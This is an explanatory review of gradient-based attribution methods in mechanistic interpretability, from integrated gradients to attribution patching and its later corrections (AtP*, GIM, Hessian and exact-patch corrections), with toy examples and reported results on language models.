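# Gradient attribution inside mechanistic interpretability since 2023

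## Input attribution and mechanistic interpretability before 2023

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic automatically, so even the people who built a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out why. Two traditions in this field address different questions about the same networks, and they developed largely separately.

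Input attribution methods try to identify which parts of a model's input mattered to its output. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) framed the problem for images as finding which pixels contributed to a classifier's result, how much, and in which direction. Attribution methods give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score, and these scores are often drawn as a heatmap.

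Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a network compute its answer, and how. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights in place of the machine instructions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish explaining "why" a model produced an output from understanding "how" its internal workings led to it.

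### Scores for the input

The simplest attribution scores start from the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes when one input x_i changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network (backpropagation, the procedure that training also uses) computes the gradient for every input at once. Gradient times input multiplies it by the input's own value:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

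The product of the gradient and the input estimates the effect of an intervention. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that it approximates, to first order, how much the output would change if one set the input to zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model with no hidden layers to show why multiplying the gradient by the input matters. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow over ten years into a total capital C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the total is $115,000, which gradient times input splits into $105,000 and $10,000 (the paper misprints the second score as 1,000). The first investment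 accounts for most of the money even though its gradient is about a tenth of the other's.

Both scores compare what the person invested with investing nothing. This reference value is called the baseline, and someone has to choose it. Suppose the investor would have put 98,000 dollars into the first investment anyway, and nothing into the second. Multiplying each gradient by the difference from this new baseline gives 1.05 × 2,000 = 2,100 and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, which reverses the ranking. The right baseline depends on the comparison the person asking has in mind, and can't be determined from the model. For image classifiers, the usual choice is a black image. For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommended replacing each word's vector with a vector of zeros, though they acknowledged that this is not a valid input to the network.

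Unlike a linear model's gradient, a neural network's gradient varies with the input, and the gradient at the actual input can miss that input's whole effect on the output, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

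Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and ½ times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output. The same holds with many inputs:

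$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement the completeness axiom. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, and the axiom provides a way to check that approximation. If the scores do not add up to the change in the output, the sum needs more steps. In the group's 2017 experiments, 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

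Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁. An older method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from baseline to actual value, attributes half to each input. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is unique among methods of its kind, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method.

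Another axiom from the 2017 paper, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, even if their internals differ. This is sensible for studying how inputs affect the output, but mechanistic interpretability studies the internal differences that the axiom disregards.

Occlusion, which does not use gradients, replaces one input feature with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the change in output. Ancona and colleagues used it as a point of comparison for gradient methods. It measures a real effect, but it needs one run per feature, and they cite a case in which a single image took hours. It can also understate the importance of features that provide redundant information, since deleting one pixel may change little while deleting several together lowers the score. Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion and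 the gradient scores they studied are all equivalent when the model is linear. When the model is nonlinear, one number per feature is not enough to capture how the features interact.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the output score backwards layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs so that the total stays the same. In networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

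### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in terms that later circuit research adopted. Each token starts as a vector. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The stream has one vector for each token position, and each vector is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream.

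A layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted mix of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. The MLP processes each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

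After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. An activation is any intermediate value the model computes before the logits, such as a residual vector, the output of a head, or the value of one neuron.

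Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, researchers can split it exactly into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. Attribution becomes difficult when a later layer processes the sum nonlinearly.

### Circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* (2020), an essay in a series on vision networks, made the founding claim of circuit research, that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for such algorithms in a language model. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the connections through which one node's output affects another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

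A 2022 study described a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, uses for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it with the same model.

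To test such a claim, researchers ablate nodes, which means overwriting their activations with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, gave noisy results. They also argued that zero is arbitrary, because later nodes may depend on an activation's average value as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice. The size of the measured effect depends on the replacement value, just as an attribution score depends on its baseline.

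A small effect from ablating a single node is weak evidence that the node plays no part, because other components can compensate. Occlusion has the same weakness on images. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, "backup" heads that do not normally do this job took it over. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer left the model performing well, but knocking out all of them made the task impossible.

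Heads and neurons are not always good nodes either. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several, often unrelated, concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka). To get around this, researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a model's activations. It approximates an activation vector a as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, a ≈ b + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where b is the constant vector, the dⱼ are the directions and nearly all of the weights fⱼ are zero on any given input. Training favours an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is a learned feature, as distinct from an input feature such as a pixel. Researchers hope that each learned feature stands for a single concept, but they have to check this by looking at the text on which it is active. The reconstruction leaves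 an error, so the learned features never account for everything in the activation. SAEs have been widely used on language models since 2023.

### Activation patching and its cost

Ablation deletes a component's contribution. Activation patching replaces it with the component's contribution on a different input, which lets researchers ask a much narrower question. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places activation patching in a family of perturbation methods that includes work on causal mediation from 2020 and causal tracing from 2022.

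In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The experiment measures the change in a single metric, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all the activations.
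2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric, which should now be negative.
3. Pick one activation, for example the residual stream entering layer 7 at the position of the second name. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite that one vector with its stored clean value, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Record the metric again. The change from step 2 is the effect of that activation. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.

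Suppose the metric is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and the patched run gives 2. That single activation has then recovered 5 of the 6 points between the two runs. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

What patching detects depends largely on the choice of prompts. These prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so patching does not detect whatever both runs have in common, such as the prediction that a name should come next. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, but it does not cancel a bias towards one name. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, a third of the typical difference, and Nanda cancels it by averaging over pairs with the names swapped.

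Nanda found that in the early layers, the effect is entirely at the second mention of the name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last position in the sentence without passing through any token in between. Patching shows where the information is but not how the model uses it. The result would look the same whether heads in those layers pass on the fact that a name is repeated, or pass on the name itself and later heads rule it out.

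The direction of patching also matters. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether disturbing that activation breaks a working run, which is closer to ablation. Nanda considers both tests informative but sees sufficiency as much stronger evidence.

The drawback is that each patched activation needs its own forward pass. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small on the bag prompt, this means fewer than 200 short runs. The largest version of GPT-2, also from 2019, has 48 layers and, by the dimensions Nanda gives, 1,200 attention heads. For one pair of 100-token prompts, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, and patching all 307,200 MLP neurons the same way would take about 31 million. There are also 705,000 edges between heads in different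 layers, even without separating them by position. Larger models need more passes because they have more components, and each pass takes more compute.

Nanda allows that such counts are somewhat unfair to activation patching, because a researcher can first patch each head across all positions, which takes 1,200 runs, and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. Starting with whole layers takes even fewer runs. But Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the correct answer, and when a coarse patch includes both a helpful and a harmful head, their effects can cancel and go unnoticed. Nanda proposed estimating all the patches together from the gradient of the metric, which a single backward pass computes, so that a fine-grained search of a large model would not need a rerun for every component.

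## Attribution patching as an estimate of an intervention

Nanda called this estimate attribution patching. It treats a patch as a small step and assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate along it. Take the corrupted run and single out one activation a, such as the output of one attention head at one position. If nothing else changes except the way later layers respond to a, the metric is a function m(a) of that activation alone. Activation patching moves a from its corrupted value to its clean value and measures the change in m exactly. A Taylor expansion writes the same change as a series:

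$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) = \delta\cdot\nabla m(a_{\text{corr}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \dots, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}$$

Here ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the gradient itself changes as a moves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

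$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla m(a_{\text{corr}})$$

When the activation is a vector, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch without a patched run. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every clean activation, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every corrupted activation, and one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted run gives the gradient for every activation. All the patches in a sweep start from that corrupted run, so they can share the same gradients. Scoring a component then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

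A backward pass needs about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times by comparing this with the 120,000 forward passes needed for the heads of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

Linearity also makes the scores easy to combine within a layer. The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers doesn't work, because a head in layer 7 can act through a head in layer 8, and the sum would count that part of the effect twice. With exact patching, even two heads in the same layer can have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

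If zero replaces an activation a and the gradient is taken at a, the estimated change in the metric m is (0 − a)·∇m(a), or −a·∇m(a). This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, because gradient times input estimates how much the metric would fall if the activation were removed. Nanda's setup takes the gradient at the corrupted value, so if that value were zero, the formula would use the gradient at zero, which usually gives a different number.

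### Two toy metrics

The estimate can go wrong when the function being patched saturates. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients gives the example m(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a). Suppose a is 0 on one run and 2 on the other, so that patching a from 0 to 2 has a true effect of 1. The slope at a = 0 is 1, and multiplying it by the step of 2 gives an estimate of 2, twice the true effect. The slope at a = 2 is 0, so a researcher who takes the gradient on that run would get an estimate of 0 and miss the component altogether.

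The second function is m(a) = 3a − a², and the patch moves a from 0 to 1. The true effect is m(1) − m(0) = 2. The slope at 0 is 3, so attribution patching predicts 3. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 1² = −1. Adding this to the estimate gives the true effect of 2. The correction is exact because the function has no terms above second order.

The same correction does not help with the first function. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a = 1, so the second derivative is zero at both ends of the step, and neither end gives any information about the kink between them. Finding the kink requires gradients at points in between. Averaging gradients along a path includes such points, but it requires more backward passes.

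### Early tests on heads and edges

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads, the vectors inside the heads, and the outputs of most whole layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP.

The size of the step probably explains the trouble with the residual stream. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the whole stream. One head's output is a small part of the stream, while a residual stream patch replaces all of it at that position. For the first MLP, Nanda suggests that later layers use its output as an extended embedding of the token. The vocabulary has about 50,000 separate tokens, and there is little reason to expect the metric to change steadily between one token's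 vector and another's.

Nanda proposed using the technique to find candidates, which researchers would then check with exact patches or stricter tests. When it is used this way, a false positive adds one extra run, but a false negative is much worse because nobody checks a component that appears to do nothing.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate from components to the connections between them. A node's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so changing one edge means changing one term in that sum. Their method, edge attribution patching, works as follows:

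1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and store the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run one backward pass on the clean run and store the gradient of the metric at the input of every node.
3. Score the edge from node i to node j by multiplying the difference in i's output by the gradient at j's input.
4. Average the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs, sort the edges, and keep the top k as the circuit.

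The paper compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a 2023 algorithm that works through the graph and removes edges whose exact patches barely change the metric. It tested how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks: indirect object identification, completing Python docstrings, and "greater-than", in which the model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. Over the full range of thresholds, edge attribution patching separated circuit edges from other edges best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third.

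Accurate estimates do not explain this success. On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects fit the exact ones only weakly (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because the slope of an ordinary regression line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so two sets of scores with nearly equal standard deviations would give a slope of about 0.5 from scatter alone.

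The evidence from individual edges is better. For the edges with the most extreme scores, the metric followed a concave curve, like 3a − a², as the activation moved gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The slope at the start therefore overestimated the total change.

A poor approximation to exact patching can beat ACDC, which uses exact patching, because the benchmark measures only whether the edges that people chose rank near the top of the list. A method can do well without estimating effect sizes accurately or ordering the edges within the circuit correctly. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect. Exact patching still improved the results on the docstring task, where using edge attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

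Attribution patching can also fail completely with some metrics. The ACDC paper recommended the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so every gradient there is zero. Every edge then gets a score of zero, whatever its real effect. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

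### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) looked for attribution patching's false negatives. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Following Nanda's suggestion, they ranked components by attribution patching, verified them in that order with exact patches, and counted how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects. They patched corrupted values into the clean run, so the gradient came from the clean run.

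Many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. The dot product of the current position's query and an earlier position's key gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns a position's scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. As a single score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in that token's score makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though a patch can change the score enough to take the weight away.

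As an invented example, suppose that a token's score exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores by 6. Its softmax weight is then 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the slope gives an estimated fall in weight of 0.02, but the weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 40. The error arises in the same way as in the first toy metric, except that softmax bends smoothly where that metric has a kink.

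Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the softmax step exactly. For each patched query or key, they recalculate the attention weights and multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. Only the part of the network after the softmax is then approximated linearly. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes because it skips the rest of the model.

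The other failure occurs when effects cancel. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it estimates the total as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

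Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the resulting score shows the full direct effect of 10. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these scores, so one large value is enough to make a component noticeable. The method needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves that number. The final score indicates that a component might matter but no longer estimates the patch effect, so it suits a search that goes on to verify each candidate.

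The two fixes together make up AtP*. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention components, and GradDrop corrected the worst misses among MLP neurons. In two of the three cases the paper highlights, the direct effect was more than five times the total effect, as expected if cancellation caused the misses.

Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching random subsets of components or patching blocks and then splitting the promising ones. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where the patch changes far more than one detail. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, since effects that cancel on one prompt rarely cancel on all of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for single prompt pairs,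 the softmax fix alone for attention over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts. For whole layers they suggest exact patches, because there are few enough layers to patch this way and the approximation is less trustworthy for them.

Kramár and colleagues also give a way to check what the search missed. A researcher patches random subsets of the components that the search did not select and uses the results to compute an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single omitted component. Their work concerns finding and ranking components, and they did not test how close the estimated effects were in size to the exact ones.

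### Redundant attention and joint effects

A zero score can also be correct but misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example with three tokens in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An attention head gives the tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the attention score of either the first or the second token leaves the output at 1, because softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value. The output changes to 0 only if both scores are removed.

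The gradient shows the same thing. Write u for an attention score, s for an attention weight and g for the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial u_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where z is the output. Whenever the tokens that receive most of the weight contribute equally, the differences g_j − g_k vanish and the gradient does too. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

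In this case attribution patching estimates activation patching perfectly well, because the exact effect of each single patch is also zero. The disagreement is about which effect one should want. Edin and colleagues compare the situation to a firing squad with two soldiers: stopping either one would not save the prisoner, but few people would conclude that neither is responsible. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims at the effect of changing several interacting parts together. It alters the backward pass in three places:

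- It recomputes the softmax as if the attention were spread more evenly. Tokens with different values then enter the sum, and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, weakening one component makes the normalisation amplify all the others, which hides part of the loss.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input.

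The last two rules come from work on layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods. Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an example. An input X = 3 gives a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product by 180. The product's gradient with respect to X is 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change, and halving corrects it.

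The product in this example is 20X², so the second-order term of the Taylor expansion would make the same correction. But halving works only when the replacement value is zero. If a patch changes X from 3 to 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The plain gradient gives an estimate of 120, and halving it gives 60. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification for another reason: a single component may feed mostly into the query or mostly into the key.

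GIM did well when Edin and colleagues used it to choose edges for circuits. On a public benchmark that measures how fully circuits of different sizes preserve a behaviour, it averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version that averages gradients along a path. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, it scored about the same as path averaging. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether the joint effect is the right target depends on the causal question, and that they assume all interacting attention scores change together.

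### Curvature in the rest of the network

The fix for saturated attention deals with a nonlinearity right next to the patched activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds downstream. They start from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, the largest part of the error when the step δ is small. H describes the curvature of the whole computation from the patched activation to the metric, including every later layer.

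They tested whether local curvature could stand in for this by comparing the second derivative of the full network with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750 per cent, far worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang describe AtP* as a method that relies on local curvature. That description fits its softmax fix but not GradDrop, which deals with effects that pass through later layers.

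Computing H in full would be impossibly expensive, since it has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation. The correction needs only the product of H with one vector, the step δ, and there is a standard trick for that. The first backward pass gives the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by δ gives a single number, and a second backward pass through that number gives Hδ. One more dot product with δ yields the term to add:

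$$\text{corrected score} = \delta\cdot\nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The corrected formula can overshoot on large steps because the curvature changes along the way. Zhang and Wang also divide the step into K equal parts and apply the formula to each. Under their assumptions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The same quantity gives a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate:

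$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\delta\cdot\nabla m|}$$

For 3a − a², with a going from 0 to 1, the score is 1/3, which matches the estimate of 3 being off by 1. A score near 1 means that the correction could cancel the estimate or double it. For the function with the kink, the score at a = 0 is zero, which would normally mean a perfectly reliable estimate, but the estimate is twice the true effect.

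Zhang and Wang's theory excludes such cases because it requires the second derivative to exist and change gradually over the whole step. Softmax and the activation functions in the models they tested are smooth enough, but ReLU is not. Taking several steps reduces the error from the kink. With five steps from 0 to 2, the gradients at the start of each step are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of 1.2. The improvement comes entirely from sampling the gradient at more places, since every second-order term is still zero.

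They tested the correction on GPT-2 small, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with models ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and factual completion. The main measure is the average error in the scores of the five components with the largest exact effects on each task, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows some of the results for attention heads.

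| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Gradient averaged over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
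| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On indirect object identification, the five-step correction removes more than 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step greatly increases the error because the patch is too large for the expansion. According to the paper's text, the one-step correction reduces error on attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but only one of the fourteen model-task pairs in its main table shows a reduction that large. That pair is the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, where the error falls from 7.4 to 0.6 per cent. Excluding the Pythia-410M result above, the other reductions range from about 4 to 62 per cent.

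Averaging gradients along the path barely improves the estimates for factual completion, and curvature may not be the reason. For a single component, the average must approach the exact effect as more points are sampled, just as integrated gradients must approach completeness. In Gemma-2-2B, however, two different ways of sampling the path both leave an error of about 41 per cent, and their errors on factual completion are also nearly equal in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Either the metric jumps within a very short stretch of the path, or these scores differ from the exact patches for some reason other than the path's shape.

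Better estimates changed some conclusions about circuits. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 indicates that the original estimate is suspect. Over the whole task the gain was small. Attribution patching had already found 95 per cent of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, and the corrected ranking found all of them.

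The reliability score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. Among 3,600 components in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of these had errors that large. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest steps or the smallest true effects.

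Zhang and Wang also ran GIM on the same tasks. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7 per cent and attribution patching's was 18.1 per cent. This does not contradict GIM's results on circuits, because Zhang and Wang measured error against exact patches of one head at a time, and GIM is designed to depart from those.

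The compute required for the correction is harder to justify than its accuracy. Attribution patching scores all components at once, but the correction must be computed separately for each one, because a joint calculation would include interactions between them. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head per prompt for the one-step version and ten for the five-step version. They compare the correction with averaging gradients over ten points for each head, which would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task in the largest models. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

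An exact patch, however, requires one forward pass per head and prompt, which is less computation than either version of the correction, and it has no approximation error. A researcher who distrusts a head's score can patch that head directly. Zhang and Wang patched every head to obtain their reference values.

They propose correcting only the heads with high reliability scores, and report that this keeps 97 per cent of the benefit with 28 per cent of the computation. But the reliability score contains the same product Hδ as the correction, so scoring a head already requires the computation needed to correct it. This objection weakens the case for using the correction in practice, but does not affect the finding about where the error comes from.

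### Correcting the estimates with exact patches

In a follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use their compute for exact patches instead. They observe that the errors of many components on a given prompt tend to be in the same direction. An exact patch therefore replaces one estimate with the true value and also indicates how far off the neighbouring estimates are likely to be.

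The Guided-AP method allows 256 exact patches per layer. It sorts the layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches a small sample from each. It then adds the median error in this sample to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The obvious alternative is to patch the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and leave the other estimates uncorrected.

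At the same running time, Guided-AP's average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than this alternative's on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, and 14 to 18 per cent lower in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. On a smaller set of prompts, Guided-AP was also more accurate than the Hessian-based corrections and path averaging at the settings they tried.

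The correction mostly improves estimates of small effects. Both methods found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction adds little if a short list is all that is needed. It may help a lot or not at all in reaching a fixed level of accuracy, depending on the task. To bring the total error down to 1 per cent of the total effect in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than checking the largest estimates on indirect object identification. On subject–verb agreement, 32 plain checks were enough and took about a third as long as Guided-AP.

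Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct estimates on new prompts without further patching. This cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 per cent, probably because the method had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors there were not typical. Where the correction helped, it took between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial measurements had used. For shorter analyses, exactly patching the heads with the largest estimates worked better for the same compute.

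## Integrated gradients applied to internal components

Averaging the gradient along a path corrects for saturation. In the ReLU toy metric, multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the step of 2 gives the true effect of 1.

To score an attention head in a language model with integrated gradients, a researcher has to choose what to vary along the path. They can change the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so that the head's output changes with it, or they can keep the prompt fixed and replace the head's output with intermediate values.

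The researcher also has to decide whether to multiply the gradient by the change in the activation at every step, or to average the gradients first and multiply once at the end. For an input feature, both give the same score because the input changes by the same amount at every step. An internal activation usually changes by different amounts from step to step, or reverses direction, so the two calculations give different scores. Researchers therefore use the name "integrated gradients" for at least three different quantities when they apply the method inside a model.

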